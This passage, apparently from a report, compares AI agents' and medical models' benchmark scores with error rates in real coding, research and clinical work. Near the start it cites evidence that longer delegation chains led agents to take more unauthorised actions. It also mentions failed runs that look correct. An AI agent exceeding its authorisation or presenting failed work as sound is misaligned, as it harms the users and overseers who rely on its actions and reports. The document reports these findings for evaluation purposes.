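Multiplying the failure rates of separate checks is least reliable for language models when one model checks its own work. Pan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together. They also cite evidence that, in some systems where a central agent delegates work down a hierarchy, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions even as the agents completed more tasks. Adding agents can therefore raise both the success rate and the rate of harm.

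Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. In the family of spatial questions from *Humanity's First Exam* described earlier, most of the wrong answers fell on a single version. Two equally capable models would both be wrong on about 13% of that family's questions, whereas multiplying their average error rates would predict only 4%. This family is an extreme case, so the usual difference is probably smaller. Two wrong answers may also differ, in which case comparing them would at least reveal a problem.

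Models probably share some weaknesses because companies train them in similar ways on overlapping text. A different kind of checker is likely to share fewer of them. For example, a document that misleads two models has no effect on a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical failures are independent in computers with separate casings and power supplies, but not that design errors are.

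### Regulators and language models

For complex systems, the FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible and instead accepts a process it calls development assurance. Engineers write down everything the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This work must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse consequences. Aviation regulators do not expect software makers to show through testing that they meet the billion-hour requirement. Littlewood and Strigini note that this requirement, as usually stated, excludes software faults.

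Language models do not fit this approach well either, because developers do not write down each thing a model should do. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, notes that the behaviour of any system that learns from data may be difficult to specify fully through a chain of requirements, and that its performance depends heavily on the data used in training and in operation. EASA asks instead for evidence about the data, robustness tests, a declared range of operating conditions and monitoring after the system enters service. It also insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

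EASA classifies AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover Levels 1 and 2. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that their technical scope includes generative AI, which includes language models. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal also encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", a form of staged release. EASA's June 2026 draft guidance also explores Level 3 and covers more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

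None of this means that language models are approved for safety functions. In its paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA mentions them only as an emerging technology to be discussed at an event that month. Airlines are studying less critical uses. At another EASA event, Lufthansa Group described its investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model.

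The September paper does contain a principle that would apply to such an assistant. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. So a technician who looks up every suggested repair in the approved manual could use a fairly unreliable assistant, but a technician who acts on the suggestions directly would need a qualified assistant. A second language model would be a doubtful substitute for the manual unless tests had shown that the two models rarely make the same mistakes.

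A human check does not automatically satisfy the principle, and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error, so an aircraft maker cannot just multiply a system's failure rate by the rate at which pilots miss failures. If safety depends on the crew's response, the maker must verify that the system gives a warning and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Rahman and colleagues found that the final step of a language model's failed run usually looks correct, so there is often no such warning.

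## Benchmark scores compared with real software and research work

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source software project, but a maintainer reads it before merging it into the official version. Researchers can therefore compare the benchmark result for an agent's code with the judgment of someone who would have to maintain that code for years.

### Code that passes its tests but is not ready to merge

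In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, on 18 tasks from two large projects, a JavaScript library called stdlib-js and a Python testing tool called hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's solutions passed the maintainers' tests, which it had not seen, 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 solutions, each to a different task, and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial extra work.

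Only four of those 15 solutions had passed the tests, so finding no successes is weaker evidence than it looks. Zero successes in four trials is compatible with a true success rate as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three.

All four solutions that passed the tests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not do the job correctly despite passing. The solutions that failed had similar problems with testing, documentation and formatting, so passing was a poor guide to quality in those areas.

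METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing solution fit to merge, about a third of the time the original maintainers took for the whole job. The estimate is rough, and METR's reviewers were not the maintainers. Both projects also have stricter standards than many companies apply to their own software, and METR used a simple scaffold that others could probably improve.

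In high-stakes settings, the kind of fault matters more than the number of faults. Missing documentation, for example, wastes time but doesn't injure anyone. The study shows that a pass rate can greatly overstate how much work is finished, but the study provides much weaker evidence about how often an agent's code is dangerous.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old. METR returned to the subject in March 2026 with a note on SWE-bench itself, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes). The problem was therefore not limited to the two projects in the first study.

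### Building the maintainer's standard into the grader

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark that grades agents on whether a maintainer would accept their work. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 open-source developers to write tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. A solution that fails any of their blocking criteria scores zero. Other criteria adjust the scores of solutions that pass these.

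FrontierCode's prompts deliberately leave things out. For example, a prompt may mention a bug in one part of a program when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and the agent is expected to fix both, as a careful engineer would. Most coding benchmarks specify a task in detail. Cognition quotes a Terminal-Bench 4.0 prompt that lists the features to omit and the exact speedup the hidden tests require.

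In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on the new version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. The same models had scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 44.2% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and fewer blocking criteria. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28, so a buyer can't convert a pass rate from one standard to another by subtracting a fixed amount. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison.

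The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of the model's solutions that a maintainer would merge. In Artificial Analysis' 132-task version of the benchmark, a solution gets zero if it fails a blocking check and between 70% and 100% otherwise, according to the *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. If Cognition's scores follow the same range, an average of 49.1% means that between 49% and 70% of solutions passed the blocking checks.

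FrontierCode may also hold agents to a higher standard than people have to meet in the original projects. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found overlooked cases in the merged changes. In one audit, an agent found a security flaw in code that human maintainers had already accepted. Such checking is worthwhile, given that OpenAI considers about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro broken. But a fair comparison between agents and people would also need the score of a human contributor who works from the same short prompt.

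### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

Even a strict benchmark consists of tasks that somebody selected in advance. OpenAI has records of the tasks its staff give to agents at work, and in November 2026 it published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which estimates how often the agents succeed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

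OpenAI described its method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier judged from the work whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change an error rate substantially. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, and the classifier finds 30 successes, 30 failures and 40 uncertain outcomes. Excluding the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The uncertain tasks are probably not a random sample, because a plausible but mistaken analysis may leave no clear record of failure, unlike a program that crashes.

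The rate also depends on the condition "without human intervention". In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. If that proportion still held in October, a 35% success rate without help would imply at least 70% with help. The proportion has probably fallen since September, so 70% may be too high. Still, agents that fail 65% of the time when working alone could fail much less often when users correct them along the way.

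Success also varied greatly with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second figure as a result about "core software engineering", which is too broad because the figure covers one specialised kind of code. Some of the difference may arise because an agent has little opportunity to fail when it watches a training run in which nothing goes wrong.

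These are still some of the best available figures for transfer, because they come from real tasks and include the vague requests that benchmark designers avoid. However, they come from an unusual workplace, OpenAI, where researchers know the models well and can usually spot a bad result. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that these researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would nevertheless give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, which suggests that agents with a high failure rate can still be useful to people who are able to discard the failures.

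### Benchmark horizons and field horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these records to argue that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam estimated how long a task agents can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google, and compared this with the 80% horizon that the same models should have on METR's tasks. The benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the estimate for Google.

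For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam converted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, into a METR horizon. METR did not measure these horizons itself. Horizons grow by doubling, so any error in the conversion multiplies. If the conversion is two doublings too high, the horizon is four times too long, and a 33-fold gap is really about eightfold.

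METR's own measurements, though only a partial check, make the 33-fold ratio plausible. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If the best of these models has a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about five hours. Naam's other figures imply a field horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, so the gap between the two would be about 25-fold.

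Naam also gives a larger ratio, 133, which METR's data do not support. This ratio compares OpenAI's field horizon with an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. Naam's comparison is at 80% success, but 26.7 hours is about the longest horizon METR found at 50%.

The evidence from real work is also uncertain. OpenAI's two bands of task length allow a rough calculation with METR's logistic formula, if each band is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The table shows the results and how much they change under different assumptions.

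| Data and assumption | 50% field horizon | 80% field horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, as reported | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026, as reported | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| October, with success on four-to-eight-hour tasks at 30% instead of 35% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 36 minutes |
| October, if a tenth of the tasks were impossible | 3 hours 1 minute | 26 minutes |
| October, if a fifth of the tasks were impossible | 4 hours 8 minutes | 44 minutes |

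The 16 minutes in the second row is close to Naam's implied 12 minutes. But changing one of the reported success rates by five percentage points more than doubles that estimate, because both rates are far below 80% and the estimate extrapolates the curve well beyond them. At 50% success, which is closer to the reported rates, METR's longest horizon is about 12 times OpenAI's field horizon. The gap is still large, but its size depends heavily on the success rate used to measure it.

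Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, and the last two rows show its effect. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to get an improvement from an idea that doesn't work. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the remaining ones would be almost three times as long. On the full set, no agent could have an 80% horizon at any length. Impossible tasks on that scale would explain much of the gap, but not all of it. For users, they may still belong in the error rate, because an agent that reports that a request is impossible is more useful than one that invents a result.

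Another objection is that an agent's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, may be a poor predictor of its time horizon. Naam acknowledges that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. The broader argument holds even if the ratio is smaller, because benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and this favours clear-cut problems over the messier ones in a normal job.

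Critics have also suggested that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. Such a lead would not affect the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's models with themselves, but it could mean that the field results do not represent the best agents. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside the company can check whether its models are that far ahead.

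OpenAI cautions that its researchers may also be delegating different work than they did in March. Success rates could have risen without any improvement in the models if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well, or the rates could understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder ones. This weakens conclusions about the trend more than it weakens the comparison for October.

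### The size of the errors

OpenAI's success rates count each task as done or not done, so they don't show how much of a failed task the agent completed. Suppose two agents fall short of an employer's standard on every task, but one typically does 80% of the work and the other only half. Both would have a success rate of 0%, although the first leaves much less for a person to finish.

Two such models could also have the same score on an index of benchmarks, and a company choosing between them by that score would not see the difference. This is another reason to be cautious about converting an index score into a horizon for real work.

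People who grade work by hand can give partial credit, but organisations may disagree about what good work is. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* instead uses a task with known answers. In 2016, teams of statisticians competed to write a single program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated studies, working from a description of the data without seeing it. The researchers gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions 20 times and scored its programs the same way.

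Three of the 20 programs did not run. Eight performed about as well as the mid-ranked original entries, and none matched the best. Five were wildly wrong. The mildest of these had a typical error of about three standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 counts as large, and the worst two were off by more than 100 billion. The errors came from small reasoning mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the cases with the most uncertain estimates.

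The agent's success rate on this task is 85% if success means a program that runs, and 40% if it means a result comparable with that of a mid-ranking expert. The subtle failures are probably more dangerous than the spectacular ones, because any analyst would notice an effect of 100 billion standard deviations. Nearly all the programs also gave 95% intervals that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, and a reader would have no obvious reason to doubt such an interval. Many of the human entries had the same fault, though usually to a smaller degree.

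The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent because its 20 programs were first drafts, while the teams had presumably reviewed their entries. OpenAI has also released stronger models since. But unlike the merge studies and OpenAI's field data, the study measures the size of errors as well as their number.

### What faster work reveals about errors

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much time AI saves developers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster, so users' impressions may be a poor guide to an agent's value.

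METR drew the 18 tasks in its merge study from the same projects and suggested that the merge results partly explain the slowdown. A developer who gets code that works but lacks tests and documentation still has to read it, fix it and bring it up to the project's standards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up. The speedup was hard to measure, partly because some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the measured one. Many developers had also started running agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task was hard to define. METR concluded that the trial's method was no longer reliable.

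Speed and error rate are only loosely related. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes ten minutes, and if the agent has failed, the developer does the task by hand after all. With a 46% success rate, the average time is

10 + 0.54 × 60 = 42 minutes

The agent saves almost 30% of the developer's time even though it fails more often than it succeeds. It would save time at any success rate above one in six.

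Suppose the developer overlooks a third of the agent's failures. The average time drops to 32 minutes, because nobody redoes those tasks, and 18% of all tasks are delivered with a mistake. A trial that measured only time would record an improvement. Someone may eventually have to correct those mistakes, possibly months later and in another department.

The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can easily correct a manuscript after publication, but a doctor or a bank may have to find such an error before anyone acts on the result.

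The volume of work that agents do makes it harder to check. In October, the agents of an average OpenAI researcher together ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. This figure measures activity rather than useful output, but one person could not closely examine everything the agents did.

### How quickly the gap may close

Results on real work are improving fast. By the rough calculation above, the 50% horizon for work inside OpenAI grew from 51 minutes in March to more than two hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time METR now reports for its benchmark, but faster than the seven months it reported for 2019 to early 2025. Even agents that are far less reliable at work than in tests could therefore take on much longer jobs within a year or two.

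Agents did worse on the tasks that METR rated as messier, but the writer Benjamin Todd points out that their performance on those tasks improved about as fast as on tidier ones. On that view, agents will eventually be able to do messy work too, though later than tidy work. This may not apply to original research, which is messier than any of METR's tasks.

The trend at higher reliability is less clear. In METR's 2025 data, the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same pace. In OpenAI's field data, the implied 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16 between March and October. This estimate is too fragile to show that reliability has stalled, but it is what one would expect if agents were learning to do longer tasks while some short ones kept failing for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request. For a high-stakes user, whether short tasks keep failing matters more than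 the growth of the 50% horizon.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to figures published by Anthropic and reported by the Rundown AI. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself provided some of the ratings. The figures reflect how much work people entrust to the model, which is related to its error rate but also depends on how well they can check the results.

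People who predicted slow progress have usually been wrong. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although it comes from a harder set of tasks. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone except company leaders had underestimated progress. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

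These forecasts mainly concern company revenue and benchmarks, whose answers a program can grade. Nobody can yet score comparable forecasts of success in daily work, because OpenAI's published record of that success goes back only to January 2026.

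## Medicine: from exam questions to patients

Medical studies have tested language models at every stage from benchmarks to everyday use. Researchers have given models exam questions and doctors' real cases, observed members of the public and clinicians using them, and, in one trial, followed patients for two weeks afterwards. The models differ from stage to stage, so the error rates cannot be read as a single progression, but some studies measured the same model at two stages.

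### Exam questions without the expected answer

The standard exam benchmark is MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. People need about 60% to pass. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on such exams, as Bean, Payne and colleagues note in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

In 2025, Suhana Bedi of Stanford University and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on familiar answer patterns. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that the researchers replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions in which a clinician confirmed that this was the only correct choice. A model that works out the right treatment should notice that it is missing from the list, but one that merely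 links certain symptoms with certain answers is more likely to pick a wrong option.

According to Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong (9%), ChatGPT 18 (26%) and Llama 26 (38%). With so few questions, DeepSeek's true error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 18%.

Bedi told PsyPost, in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, that the idea came from an earlier set of 35 medical benchmarks. Most models had struggled with its clinical decision tasks, and the researchers suspected that these required more than pattern matching. The altered questions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they also test whether a model will reject every specific answer listed. A model that has learned that one of the listed treatments is usually right could fail even if its medical reasoning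 is sound. The experiment still shows that a small change in format can greatly increase a model's error rate on material it appears to handle well. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and the best performer, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length before it answers.

*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that the performance of models with similar leaderboard scores changed in very different ways when researchers removed images from the questions, changed the format or altered the incorrect answer options.

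Exam questions also supply all the relevant facts at once. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, in which researchers instead revealed 29 cases to 21 models in stages. Given all the facts, every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that the models did consistently worse at earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses worth testing for. Doctors who consult a model usually do so at one of those earlier steps.

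### Advice on realistic cases

OpenAI's HealthBench grades free-form answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, such as telling the user when to seek emergency care, and a model earns points for the criteria it meets. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and the older GPT-4o 32%, according to *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). An answer can earn most of its points and still omit a critical instruction, so these scores are not success rates.

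HealthBench also reports a worst-at-k score, the expected score of the worst of k answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers a question n times, and the scores from lowest to highest are s₁ to sₙ. Then

worst-at-k = Σ sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the probability that the answer ranked i is the worst in a random group of k. If four answers score 80 and one scores 20, the average is 68, worst-at-2 is 56 and worst-at-5 is 20. If every answer scores either 0 or 1, the formula gives pass^k. Worst-at-10 is the quality of the worst advice that ten patients would get if they all asked the same question.

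*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models' HealthBench scores dropped by a third in the worst case. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) took ten answers to each of 60 cases. When only the worst of the ten counted (k = 10), MedGPT, a model built for medicine, lost about a third of its score, while Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B lost two thirds. Newer models may vary less, but average scores alone would not show whether they do.

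Neither score measures how much harm a bad answer could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures this with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Eight language models generated possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and these were condensed to 4,249. Three physicians rated every action from 1 (should not be done, with severe harm if it is) to 9 (should be done, with severe harm if it is not). A model errs by recommending a harmful action or leaving out a needed one, and the error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated the potential harm as severe.

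In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next dose more slowly, with extra medication.

The study's 2026 version found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A control that always recommended doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Several specialised clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, did better than the leading general models.

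The high share of omissions makes the models' plans harder for doctors to check. A doctor reading a plan can notice a dangerous drug, but will notice a missing test only if they independently know the patient needs it. However, some of the omissions are less serious than the label suggests. Wu and colleagues found that their automatic grader was very strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. They describe the rates as indicators for this set of cases, not as rates of harm to patients. The cases were also harder than usual, since each had led a doctor to ask a specialist.

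The benchmark's 1,100 items consist of 100 cases plus ten slightly altered versions of each. Results within a case have a correlation of between 0.5 and 0.85, so by the formula for related tasks given earlier, the items provide about as much information as 116 to 183 unrelated cases. A severe-error rate of 2.9% is therefore based on the equivalent of only a handful of independent failures.

General benchmarks predicted safety only moderately well. In the first version of the study, which covered 31 models, safety scores correlated with results on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions (0.61), and LMArena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers (0.64). Each of these two benchmarks accounts for about 40% of the variation in safety between models. MedQA, the medical exam, had no statistically significant correlation with safety, so it predicted safety less well than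 the science test did. None of the benchmarks predicted whether a model would recommend everything a patient needed.

In that first version, the best model made a severe error in about 9% of cases, and the do-nothing control did so in 29%. The grading has since changed, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable. But the lowest rate for an AI system has fallen to 2.9% even though the new grading is harsher on the control, which suggests a real improvement.

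Results for late-2026 models come from *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a test by the company Cortico that ranks 20 models on 900 cases, 640 of them serious. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 12 of the serious cases, or 1.9%, but Cortico considers its lead over the next four models too small to be meaningful. GPT-6 Astra missed 14, as did GPT-6 Luna, which cost about a fiftieth as much to run. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, missed 316.

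GPT-6 Astra missed 11 of the 25 cases of pancreatic cancer (44%) but only three of the other 615 serious cases (0.5%). Its average miss rate of 2.2% is therefore much higher than the rate for most patients and far lower than the rate for those with pancreatic cancer. GPT-6.1 Sol also missed 11 of the 25, so using one of these models to check the other might not help much.

Errors in the answer key could explain some of these misses. Cortico replaced its earlier labels after finding they disagreed with a reference on 37 of 142 cases. In a blind review, the new labels matched on 96.6% of cases. The 3.4% that didn't match is larger than the best models' miss rates, so the ranking of those models depends on details of the labelling.

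### Members of the public with a chatbot

A model that gives good advice from a complete case description may do worse with a person who does not know which details to mention. Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient, listed possible medical conditions, and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

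The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant lists one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

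About 26 percentage points were lost before the model had mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 were lost between the model's suggestion and the participant's answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

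The later loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

Participants in the control group, who had no chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who had one. If a third of the people with a chatbot succeeded, about 47% of those without one would have. The choice of what to do matters more for safety, and the chatbots made no clear difference to it. About 43% of participants chose correctly, while the models alone did so in 56% of cases.

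Scores on exam questions did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and found several cases in which a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and their performance on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it. Other tests with simulated users, such as τ-bench with its simulated airline customers, may also fail to predict results with real people.

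The participants were healthy people acting out a written scenario, so they may have been calmer or less careful than someone in pain. The three models are also more than two years old, and no one seems to have published a direct replication with newer ones. Newer models might produce better questions, which would reduce the early loss, but users could still end up with several suggestions and no good way to choose among them.

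*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) covers newer models, though without human users. Six models judged how urgently a patient needed care in 60 cases, which the researchers presented in several formats. Average accuracy varied only from 79% to 84% across formats. But on the four cases that clearly needed an emergency department, where underestimating urgency is most dangerous, the share of answers that were not urgent enough ranged from 17% to 50%, depending on the format. Four cases are too few to establish either rate.

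When the cases were worded more naturally, the six models made 110 errors on those that included objective findings and 197 on those that gave only symptoms, which are usually all a person at home can report. The models were also more likely to underestimate the urgency of the symptom-only cases.

Better design of the conversation may recover some of what users leave out. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that led users through the steps of preparing for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, better matched to each patient, and similarly safe. The agents' users were also more likely to feel prepared. But the study did not test whether anyone made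 a better decision, and preparing for an appointment is safer than deciding whether to see a doctor.

### Doctors with the same kind of help

Doctors know which details matter, so they should lose less information than the public. Wu and colleagues tested 101 physicians on the NOHARM cases in April 2026. Each physician wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI significantly improved the plans, but many physicians made little use of the model, and those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

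The transcripts show a loss much like the one in Bean and colleagues' study. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or GPT-5.4 alone. Because the two made different mistakes, a second check was valuable, but the physicians got only part of that benefit.

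Wu and colleagues also found that a model revising another model's answer scored 2.6 points higher on average than one revising its own. The result depended more on which model went last, and a weak final reviewer could make a good answer worse. So adding a human or automated check does not guarantee a lower error rate.

### Clinics in Kenya

Nobody's health depended on the answers in the studies described so far. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, used a language model in live care to check clinicians' work, whereas usually the human checks the model. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a serious concern, and the clinician has to read the warning before continuing but can ignore it. The tool ran on GPT-4o, one of the models in Bean and colleagues' study.

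*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, using 39,849 visits from early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to about half of its clinicians. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, checked the notes from 5,666 visits for errors. The error rates in the table were calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

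| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first month were too small to distinguish from chance. Clinicians who saw the tool's red warnings left almost as many unresolved as colleagues who weren't shown them. Penda then made the software faster, trained staff to write notes during the visit instead of afterwards, and told clinicians how often they ignored warnings compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The model was the same throughout,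 so most of the benefit depended on how people used it.

The physician panel found errors in 21% of the diagnoses and 34% of the treatments that finished on a green signal, compared with 46% and 68% of those that finished on red. The signal was therefore useful for deciding which visits to look at again, but clinicians could not safely assume that a green result was correct.

These error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. When two physicians read the same notes, they agreed only modestly better than chance on whether the treatment contained an error. The panel also saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more down, so part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better documentation rather than better care. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote it.

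In a follow-up call eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of the tool that followed immediately, between April and July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics. Its main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged case by case. ReachMD reports failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that the tool was safe and improved clinicians' decisions.

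The gain in decisions carried over from one study to the next, but no gain in patients' health appeared. One explanation is that most of the errors made no difference within two weeks. Physicians in the earlier study found a treatment error in about half of all visits, yet only about one patient in 50 had a treatment failure in the trial. Many primary care patients recover even with imperfect treatment.

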